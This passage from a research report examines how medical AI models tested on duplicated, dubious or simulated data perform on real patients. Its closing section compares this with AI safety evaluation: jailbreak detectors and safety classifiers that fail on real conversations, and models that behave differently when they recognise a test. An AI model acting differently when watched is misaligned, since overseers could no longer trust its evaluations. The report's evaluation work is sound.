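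Roberts and colleagues judged the models from the published papers and did not run them on new patients. Some of the models might have worked, but the papers contained no good evidence that they did.

### Duplicates among 565,000 scans

Developers now merge far more data than they did in 2020. One collection of 3D scans from that year held about 1,000 images, while one from 2025 holds about 300,000. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg gathered 564,885 scans from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,487 pairs of duplicates.

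To compare so many scans, the team shrank each one to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 blocks and recorded whether each block was brighter or darker than the median. This produced a string of 4,096 ones and zeros, called a perceptual hash. The team counted two scans as duplicates if their strings differed in at most 100 places. A copy with slightly different brightness would still match, but a rotated or cropped copy might not. This method found 56,051 pairs, including 44,727 with identical strings. The team found the other 62,436 pairs by adapting the method to particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand.

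The number of pairs overstates the duplication, because five copies of one scan make ten pairs. Deleting the surplus copies would remove 40,635 scans, or 7.2% of the collection, but the copies were spread across many datasets. The team counted 782 datasets from OpenNeuro, a repository of brain data, as one, which left 253 datasets. Of these, 136 shared at least one scan with another, and 107 formed a single connected cluster.

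There is probably more duplication than the method detected. Kirchhoff and colleagues inspected 5,000 pairs, each a scan and its closest match. Of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan. If one scan in such a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test set, the model is still tested on a patient it was trained on.

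### How one scan reaches both training and test data

LiTS is a set of CT scans for training networks to outline liver tumours. The same scans make up the liver part of another public set, the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD). AbdomenCT-1K, a collection from 2020, and CT-ORG, a dataset for outlining several organs, also include them.

Suppose a developer trains a network on AbdomenCT-1K and chooses CT-ORG for external validation. The two have different names and purposes, so the choice looks sound. But a single patient's scan can take two routes:

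- LiTS / MSD liver set → AbdomenCT-1K → training data
- LiTS → CT-ORG → test data

For this patient, the "external" test measures performance on a training case. If 30 of 100 test scans are copies of training scans, and the network is right on 99% of the copies and 80% of the rest, its measured accuracy will be about 86%. The developer would expect 86% at a new hospital but get 80% at best.

The same overlap can spoil internal validation. AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a later collection, includes both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG. If two copies of a scan remain in a merged set and the developer holds out a random 20% of scans for testing, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set. In five-fold cross-validation, the copies have about an 80% chance of landing in different folds, in which case the network trains on one copy whenever it is tested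 on the other. To prevent this, curators have to trace each source by hand. As collections include more public datasets, fewer remain that a developer can use as an independent test.

Kirchhoff and colleagues did not measure how much duplicates have inflated any published score. In the preterm birth studies, near-copies made by oversampling greatly inflated the AUC. A 7% overlap spread evenly across a collection would inflate scores much less, but some pairs of datasets overlap by far more than 7%.

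### Two Kaggle datasets of unknown origin

Unlike most scans, a table of numbers may not come from real patients. Kaggle, a website owned by Google, hosts over 550,000 datasets uploaded by its users. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of the most popular medical ones. The first covers about 5,000 people and is meant for predicting stroke. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, a paper that used this dataset, lists columns including age, hypertension, heart disease, marital status, blood glucose and smoking. The second covers 100,000 people and is meant for predicting diabetes.

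The researchers checked both datasets against nine items about data provenance from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. The datasets met none of the nine, according to the team's university, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026). Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data was collected.

The datasets' contents were also suspicious. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Real records nearly always have gaps, because patients skip appointments and doctors don't order every test. ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian report based on *Nature*'s coverage, adds that the diabetes table had only 18 different blood glucose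 values for 100,000 people.

Some of these signs are stronger than others. Identical rows can occur in real data when there are few columns and the values are rounded, and someone could have deleted incomplete records before uploading the file. The glucose values are much harder to explain, because laboratories report glucose in small enough steps that a population of this size should have hundreds of different values. Gibson and colleagues say only that they could not verify the authenticity of either dataset, and they have not proved that anyone invented the data.

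According to ERR Novaator, the person who uploaded the stroke data said it came from a confidential source, and the person who uploaded the diabetes data declined to name the source, citing privacy rules.

The same problem may affect the study by Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan described earlier. The clinical records they merged with a telephone survey match the Kaggle diabetes table in size and subject. If they are the same data, the clinical model's high AUC is little evidence of how well it would perform on real patients.

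### How the datasets spread

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from the two datasets. They had counted 124 in their February 2026 preprint, the figure given in most of the early news coverage. The models were also cited in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that this has a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the original data.

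The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Developers had built 11 of the models into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly available. A patent for a medical device cited one of the models.

Three models had evidence of clinical use, though as Retraction Watch describes it, this evidence consists of the developers' own statements. One paper said that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its authors were introducing their model at a local heart clinic. News reports differ on the locations. Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) mentions hospitals in Indonesia and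 Spain, while ERR Novaator also mentions a heart clinic in the United States that tried a model on a small group of patients.

Some authors described the origin of the stroke data in detail, but their descriptions conflict. Retraction Watch lists the claimed sources as clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey, and "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the WHO. At most one of these can be the source of the whole file. Readers of only one paper would have had no reason to doubt its description.

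When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one paper online, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. In July 2026, another team defended its choice of the stroke dataset by saying more than 100 articles had used it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* found the team had taken that number from Barnett's work, which had used it to show the extent of the problem.

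M. Karpagam, a computer engineer whose model was among those criticised, offered a better defence. She told reporters that developers often use public data to test an algorithm's design and that her team had not intended to draw clinical conclusions. Comparing two algorithms on artificial data is reasonable if the paper says that this is all it does. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, for example, states that the documentation for its 1,000 records does not show whether they are real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, and treats them only as a benchmark. This defence does not cover most of the 125 studies, because they made recommendations for practice.

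A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the site are "entirely legitimate", but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". The company relies on users to describe their data, and said that neither dataset broke its terms of service. The distinction between legitimate uses and medical evidence is sound, but it only protects patients if users know which datasets are synthetic. The person who uploaded the stroke data had claimed that the source was confidential, which would suggest to users that the data came from real patients.

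### Retractions and removals

In April 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper whose author had cited 25 others, because the authors could not show where the data came from or whether they were accurate. By 10 July, according to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets, about 6% of the total. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI, which together had published 31 of the papers, said they were investigating or would investigate. The researchers want all the papers to carry a warning, and the online tools to be taken down until someone confirms where the data came from.

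In July 2026, Kaggle removed a different stroke dataset, a collection of photographs that supposedly showed the drooping faces of stroke patients. Many of the pictures showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke, and some showed politicians and film stars. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then traced four photographs to a Canadian dental journal, and Kaggle took the collection down after the journal complained about copyright. *Scientific Reports* had already retracted a paper based on these photographs on 29 June. When Retraction Watch reported the removal, the table of stroke data was still online and researchers were still training models on it.

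Similar cases suggest that the two datasets are not isolated. Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* describes a Kaggle collection of unverified photographs of children that researchers had used in work on autism. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) describes more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no information about the owner's blood type. If so, the accuracies reported in those papers cannot measure how well the models predict blood type.

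These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers found them by looking at suspicious datasets. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the first few were typical.

### How often papers test on other patients

Many models are never tested on patients from another source, even when they were trained on real patient data. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) surveyed 13 years of studies in leading medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4% used data from a different setting for validation.

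Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found a somewhat higher share in their review of 169 models for kidney disease:

| Most independent test reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| No clear held-out or external test | 136 |
| Held-out patients from the same cohort | 12 |
| Patients from another place or institution | 17 |
| An independent cohort or dataset | 4 |

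The first row may include studies that used cross-validation, and the reviewers did not guess at details that a paper left out, so the table partly measures poor reporting. But only 12 studies had checked calibration, and the reviewers judged the evaluation in 164 studies to have a high risk of bias.

The review also found that 122 of the studies used measurements from about the time of diagnosis to decide whether a patient already had the disease, rather than to predict a future outcome. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine. A model that receives these measurements can reconstruct much of the diagnosis from its definition, which may help explain why accuracy often came close to 100% on small public benchmarks. Suleiman and colleagues recorded which studies shared a dataset so that they would not count repeated success on one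 benchmark as independent confirmation. The defenders of the Kaggle stroke data made that mistake when they counted the articles that used it.

In the better studies, models performed moderately worse at other hospitals. One model's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.85, and another model's C-index, a similar measure for outcomes over time, fell from 0.903 to 0.851. These drops are much smaller than those in the worst COVID-19 experiments, although teams that arrange an external test probably also take more care with their training data.

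### Unsupported accuracy and actual harm

An audit can show that a model's published accuracy is unsupported, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong about patients or whether anyone received the wrong treatment because of it. Exame reports no confirmation that the stroke and diabetes models led to wrong diagnoses. To measure the models' errors, researchers would need to run them on patients with known outcomes, but Gibson and colleagues analysed only the datasets and the literature.

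A model trained on invented records could rank real patients fairly well. Anyone making up stroke data would probably give more strokes to older people and those with high blood pressure, and the model would learn this pattern. But its predicted risks would not be based on real stroke rates, because the inventor chose the share of people with a stroke at each age. A model trained on data of known origin can still be inaccurate. The pneumonia network that learned to tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones had trained on images of well-known origin.

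### What to ask about a dataset

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced a 2015 version, lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. Under the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, authors should describe the participants for each data source where applicable, including key dates, the number of outcome events, follow-up time, missing data and differences between demographic groups. Reporting the number of events for each source would immediately reveal source-label confounding.

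TRIPOD+AI covers datasets made from other datasets in less detail. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short machine-readable record for these datasets, called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance). It lists the parent datasets and records whether the curator reused all or part of each one, what changes they made to the images, and how they handled duplicates. Developers can also use the group's website to compare their scans with about 526,000 stored hashes without uploading patients' images.

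A reader who wants to know whether a reported accuracy could hold for real patients needs both kinds of information.

| Question | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which institution collected the data, and who there can confirm it? | Papers named several different origins for one stroke dataset |
| When, where and for what purpose? | Developers used scans meant for research on image reconstruction as tumour-free controls |
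| Which patients were eligible? | Every control in some COVID-19 sets was a child |
| Who made the diagnosis, and how? | "Stroke" photographs showed Bell's palsy |
| How many sick and healthy patients came from each source? | A network can score well by recognising the source |
| Which values were missing, and what filled the gaps? | Every survey respondent had the same blood glucose |
| Which cases are copies, interpolations or synthetic? | Near-copies of test patients can enter the training data |
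| Which earlier datasets does this one contain? | The same liver scan appears in AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG |

Authors often leave such questions unanswered. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that papers on COVID-19 models followed the TRIPOD reporting guidelines poorly, and that those using machine learning did significantly worse than those using conventional statistics. But the reviewers judged the two groups by different versions of the TRIPOD checklist, and the newer version may account for part of the difference.

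A completed record is also only as reliable as the person who fills it in. Researchers who attributed the stroke data to clinics or consultants had, for example, answered the first question in the table. Readers can check some answers themselves in a few minutes by counting duplicate rows, missing entries and distinct values. These checks would have raised doubts about both Kaggle tables. Readers can also write to the institution named. Keeping patients anonymous seldom requires hiding which hospital treated them, and without the hospital's name nobody can confirm that the patients exist.

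## Health chatbots tested with simulated and with real patients

Watson for Oncology was trained on patients invented by doctors. Developers of health chatbots also use invented patients for testing, and good results on these tests may not carry over to real people. The clearest evidence comes from a study in which researchers gave written cases to three language models, then had volunteers use the same models on the same cases. The volunteers got much worse results than the models did alone. Studies in real clinics have been more encouraging about safety, but they haven't shown that patients recover better.

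### Vignettes, actors and simulated users

A written vignette is a short description of a patient, followed by questions about the diagnosis or the next step. Every model gets the same text, so comparisons are easy and fair. But the doctor who wrote the vignette has already picked out the facts that matter, so a good score shows only that the model can interpret a complete and orderly account.

Actors make the test harder because the student or chatbot has to ask for the facts. Medical schools use them in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where they learn a script and answer students' questions as the patient would.

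A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a particular person. It can hold thousands of conversations, including ones that would be dangerous for a real patient. But its messages may be clearer than a worried person's, because language models usually write fluently and stay on topic.

| What can happen with a real patient | Written vignette | Actor | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
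| The complaint is vague or changes | Absent | Only if the script includes it | Only if the instructions include it |
| The patient leaves out an important fact | Absent, because the text gives every fact | Possible, if nobody asks | Possible, but perhaps less often than in life |
| The patient misreads or ignores the advice | Absent | Seldom measured | Seldom measured |
| The patient gets better or worse | Absent | Absent | Absent |

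### The same models with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed, according to Reuters (2026). Nearly 1,300 online volunteers had to say what the condition might be and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used other sources, mostly search engines.

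Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. Volunteers using the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. The control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly better than the chatbot users. Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

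Both settings used the same three models and the same scenarios, so the drop must come from how people described the case, how the models answered those descriptions, or what people did with the answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports evidence of problems at each stage. Volunteers often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small differences in wording led to very different answers, and the answers often mixed good and bad advice that volunteers could not tell apart. Some volunteers also ignored a correct diagnosis.

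Two volunteers given the brain haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was correctly told to seek immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and was told it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark room. The second volunteer had left out the sudden onset, which is one of the main signs that separate this kind of bleed from a migraine. A doctor would have asked about it. Science News instead presents the different advice as an unexplained effect of a subtle change in wording.

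Involving people made less difference to the choice of action than to naming the condition. The models alone chose the wrong action 44% of the time, so a volunteer who gave them every fact and followed their advice would still often have done the wrong thing. Better conversation between volunteers and models would therefore help much more with naming the condition than with deciding how urgent it was.

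EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World* reports that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly real people would do. It gives no figures for the simulated patients, so it doesn't show whether those tests at least ranked the three models correctly, which would still help a developer choose between them.

The volunteers were not ill, so this was not a test on real patients. The gap could be smaller in real use, because a person with a real headache knows when it started and can answer questions that the scenario does not cover. It could also be larger, because a real patient may be frightened or confused and has to decide alone which symptoms matter, while the volunteers had a doctor's written account to work from. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions.

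### AMIE and patient actors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system for diagnostic conversations. NDTV's *Google AI Medical Assistant Shows Doctor-Level Diagnostic Reasoning* describes how Google trained the original version partly on simulated consultations, in which AI systems played both doctor and patient. Google then tested it on actors playing patients.

In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), each actor played the same patient in two text chats, one with the chatbot AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order. The actors did not know which one they were chatting with, and AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. Fox News' *Next-gen tech outsmarts doctors with more accurate diagnoses and better bedside manner* reports that the study covered 149 simulations with 20 actors and 20 doctors. The actors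 preferred AMIE on 24 of 26 measures, including empathy, and specialist doctors gave it higher scores on 28 of 32.

Alan Karthikesalingam, one of the researchers, acknowledged that typing may have disadvantaged doctors who were not used to it. A later pilot study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), supports him. It compared a newer AMIE with doctors by text, voice and video, again with actors.

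| Average score | AMIE: text / voice / video | Doctors: text / voice / video |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 78% / 78% / 82% | 58% / 78% / 73% |
| Observing and examining | 43% / 52% / 70% | 26% / 38% / 55% |
| Communication and education | 95% / 95% / 90% | 73% / 70% / 73% |

AMIE scored 21 percentage points higher than the doctors in history taking by text, but only one point higher by voice. The pilot was small and used automated scoring, so the figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that some of AMIE's lead in 2024 came from the text format. Its lead in communication did not shrink in the same way over voice.

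Other studies with actors or simulated cases gave similarly good results. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) used 105 scenarios in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine, with each actor seeing both AMIE and a doctor. In June 2026, *Nature* published a comparison of AMIE with 21 doctors over 100 scenarios of several visits each. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), AMIE matched and sometimes outperformed the doctors in treatment, choice of tests and adherence to guidelines.

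### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see them. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it.

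One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that diagnosis or something very close to it for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). Its first three entries included it for 75%, and its first choice was right for 56%.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. Agreement between AMIE and the clinician in these cases does not prove that either was right. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but this may also be because their illnesses were milder and easier to diagnose.

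Eight doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and had access to the transcript, so the similar ratings are a good result for AMIE. However, the ratings do not show how the clinicians would have done without AMIE's help.

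The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 chats. This is limited reassurance, because a system that needed stopping in 3% of chats would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without being stopped. The supervisors spoke up in three cases, once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version in *The Lancet*, instead reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications.

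The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits in this period, and 114 people started a chat. Participants had to have a single complaint, speak English as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50.

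Two real patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason the clinic had recorded for their visit. One raised a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem. An actor playing a patient would have a hidden second reason for coming only if it were in the script.

The studies with actors and in the clinic tested different versions of AMIE. The clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any medical fine-tuning, and after 50 chats the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. They had also adjusted its instructions using simulated patients. The outcome measures differed too, so the studies cannot show how much a test with actors over- or underestimates performance in a clinic. Testing the clinic version on actors with complaints like those of the 98 patients would give a much better estimate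 of this difference.

Google announced the journal version on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study had no group of patients who saw a clinician without AMIE, so it cannot show an effect on those relationships. Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ* reports that clinicians found AMIE useful in about 75% of cases. But they completed surveys for only 60 of the 98 patients, and for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Báo Mới also reports that Google plans a trial across the United States comparing visits with and without the chatbot.

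### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on far more patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes that clinical officers (practitioners with three years of training) type during a visit and comments on possible mistakes. It does not talk to patients. The studies below all used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In 2024, clinicians using the first version of the tool had to click a button to request comments. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them, but the reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians seemed to have adopted this advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 (58%), although they changed their notes in response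 to the tool in only 38% of visits overall. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had been harmed. Researchers could have detected the bad advice with vignettes, but they needed real visits to measure how often busy clinicians would accept it.

The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians might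 have prevented two patients' deaths if they had followed the alerts.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

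| Outcome | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Odds 74% higher |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds 71% higher |
| Correct use of antibiotics | No clear difference |
| Patient satisfaction | Same median score |
| Treatment failure | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it; no significant difference |

The notes clearly improved, but the improvement did not extend to patients. One possible reason is that clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better notes may reflect the model's writing more than better care. Clinicians also often disregarded the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases. The panel considered clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice unjustified in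 72% of cases.

The trial may also have been too small. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few tools of any kind achieve. A co-author told WEMU (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

WEMU also describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The 23% is a reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for clinic and clinician. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If failures were more common at such clinics, a benefit would not show in the raw rates. The adjusted result is still compatible with anything from a 45% reduction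 in the odds to an 8% increase.

These studies don't measure the gap between simulated and real cases, because nobody appears to have tested the same model in both settings. A team that overlapped with the trial's wrote a set of Kenyan vignettes. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 of them to compare clinicians with GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, but did not include GPT-4o. Running the trial's version of AI Consult on the same vignettes would be inexpensive, but it would test only the model's advice, whereas the trial measured what happened when clinicians received that advice.

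### Tests of suicide risk

Researchers have good reason to test chatbots with simulated users in conversations about suicide, because an untested chatbot could seriously harm a person in crisis. Such testing is also somewhat urgent, because Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports serious concerns about the suicide-crisis safeguards of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI said about 40 million people were using the tool every day within weeks of its release.

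Practising clinicians drew on their experience with patients to write instructions for the simulated users in VERA-MH, an open-source test. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) explains that a scoring guide is used after each conversation to assess whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked directly about suicide, followed good practice and avoided harmful replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examined this scoring in 90 conversations between three general-purpose chatbots and ten simulated users, who had four levels of suicide risk and varied in how open they were about it. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was involved, so that the researchers could compare the automated judge's ratings with theirs.

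Checking an automated judge against clinicians is sensible, because automated judges can exaggerate. In the Penda study by Korom and colleagues, GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while doctors' ratings showed only 13% fewer. But agreement with clinicians shows only that the judge rates conversations as they do. Both could give a chatbot full marks for its replies to a simulated user who is unlike any real patient.

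*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with one of six intentions, such as seeking approval for a risky decision. The researchers state that these users approximate clinical presentations and are not calibrated to real patients. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, in 20-turn conversations. A language model graded each user message on a five-step scale from no risk to an actual suicide attempt, and graded whether the chatbot's reply recognised, partly recognised or missed the risk.

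The researchers chose 20 turns because most of their pilot conversations had settled by about the fifteenth. That shows how long their simulated users had something new to say. A lonely person may talk to a companion chatbot for months and mention suicide once, indirectly, while talking about something else. If simulated users reveal their risk sooner or more plainly than real people do, these tests will make chatbots look safer than they are. The tests could also make chatbots look less safe than they are if the instructions produce unusually extreme users.

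No published study seems to have checked these simulated users against real crisis conversations. Researchers cannot simply replay an old conversation to a new chatbot, because as soon as the chatbot replies differently, the person's next message no longer fits. They could instead give the chatbot a real conversation, with consent and without names, up to the point where the person hints at suicide, and score only its next reply. If chatbots that do well on simulated hints also do well on real ones, the simulated test has some predictive value. Researchers could also compare how many turns real and simulated users take to disclose a risk, and how directly they disclose it. Neither check would rule out that a chatbot recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

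A realistic test also needs many users who are not in danger. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a risk of suicide, and a chatbot recognises 90% of these but wrongly treats 5% of the others as crises. In 100,000 conversations, it would recognise 90 of the 100 that involve a risk and send crisis messages in 4,995 that do not. Ten profiles across four levels of risk include too few people without any risk to measure this false-alarm rate. The rate could matter a great deal if users learn to ignore the messages or stop mentioning how they feel.

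## What the clinical findings show about AI safety evaluation

Conversations with simulated users at risk of suicide are one kind of AI safety evaluation. Before releasing a language model, developers also test whether it deceives users, helps with crimes or sabotages work, often in scenarios invented by a person or another model. They use the results to predict how the model will behave with real users. Many developers also run safety classifiers, which scan conversations for harmful requests or replies, and train them partly on generated examples. For several of the medical models above, test results did not predict performance on real cases, but that alone does not show that the same problem occurs in AI safety. Evidence from AI safety research is strong for some parts of this comparison and limited for others.

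| Finding in medicine | Counterpart in AI safety | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on constructed cases can be far too high | Safety classifiers do worse on text from real people | Measured for several classifiers, with exceptions |
| Networks learn the source of a case instead of the disease | Classifiers learn the style of generated text instead of its harmfulness | Mostly argued: studies measured a drop in performance but not its cause |
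| Most positive results are false if the disease is rare | Most alarms are false if harmful use is rare | Arithmetic, once the error rates are known |
| Tests need patients like those in the clinic | Tests need conversations like those in real use | Measured by one developer on its own models |
| None for X-ray classifiers | A model behaves differently because it recognises a test | Measured in some models, but the size of the effect is uncertain |

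### Safety classifiers on text from real people

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. GradSafe, a jailbreak detector, calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make it answer a prompt with "Sure", and compares this with the change typical of unsafe prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. Its AUC was 0.98 for separating these from 183 harmless chats generated by a language model, but 0.76 for separating them from 2,000 real chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The cut-off the researchers chose on the generated chats flagged 9% of those chats and 91% of the real ones.

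Several features of the test exaggerate this gap. The generated chats were mostly two turns long, while the real ones were as long as the jailbreaks. The detector scored up to three consecutive user messages at a time and kept the highest score, so longer conversations had more chances to score high. The cut-off also came from a set that was three-quarters jailbreaks, which favours flagging too much. A few of the real chats also contained jailbreak attempts. Even so, a developer with only the generated chats would not have known that the detector was unusable at that cut-off.

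GradSafe had not trained on these chats, so it cannot have learned to recognise their source. The generated chats were too easy a test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) covers detectors that were trained on synthetic conversations made from templates. Two of these detectors had an AUC of 0.49 or less, no better than chance, on human-written attacks and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user messages.

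The same paper tested two published safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3, which had not trained on the synthetic conversations, scored 0.996 on them but only 0.695 on attacks and chats from real people. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the human material, close to its synthetic score. The synthetic test therefore could not show which classifier would also do well on human material. However, the human attacks and harmless chats came from different sources, so even Qwen3Guard's score may partly reflect differences in style.

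Hate-speech detectors show a similar pattern. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison and again found that detectors did much worse on text written by people than on text written by language models. The comparison uses F1, which depends partly on the share of hateful text in each dataset, so some of the difference may be unrelated to who wrote the text.

These studies measured a drop in performance but did not isolate its cause. DeGrave and colleagues swapped letters between X-rays to show that their network was using the letters. In an equivalent experiment, researchers would rewrite real harmful messages in the style of a language model and check whether a classifier's scores change.

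*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) made a similar comparison with language models instead of classifiers. The researchers had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and a moderation program still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful. Tests on these 184 pairs showed no significant difference between the real and rewritten posts, which suggests that machine-written style mattered little in that setting. But each rewritten post kept the meaning of a real one, so the experiment does not show whether posts invented from scratch would cover what people write.

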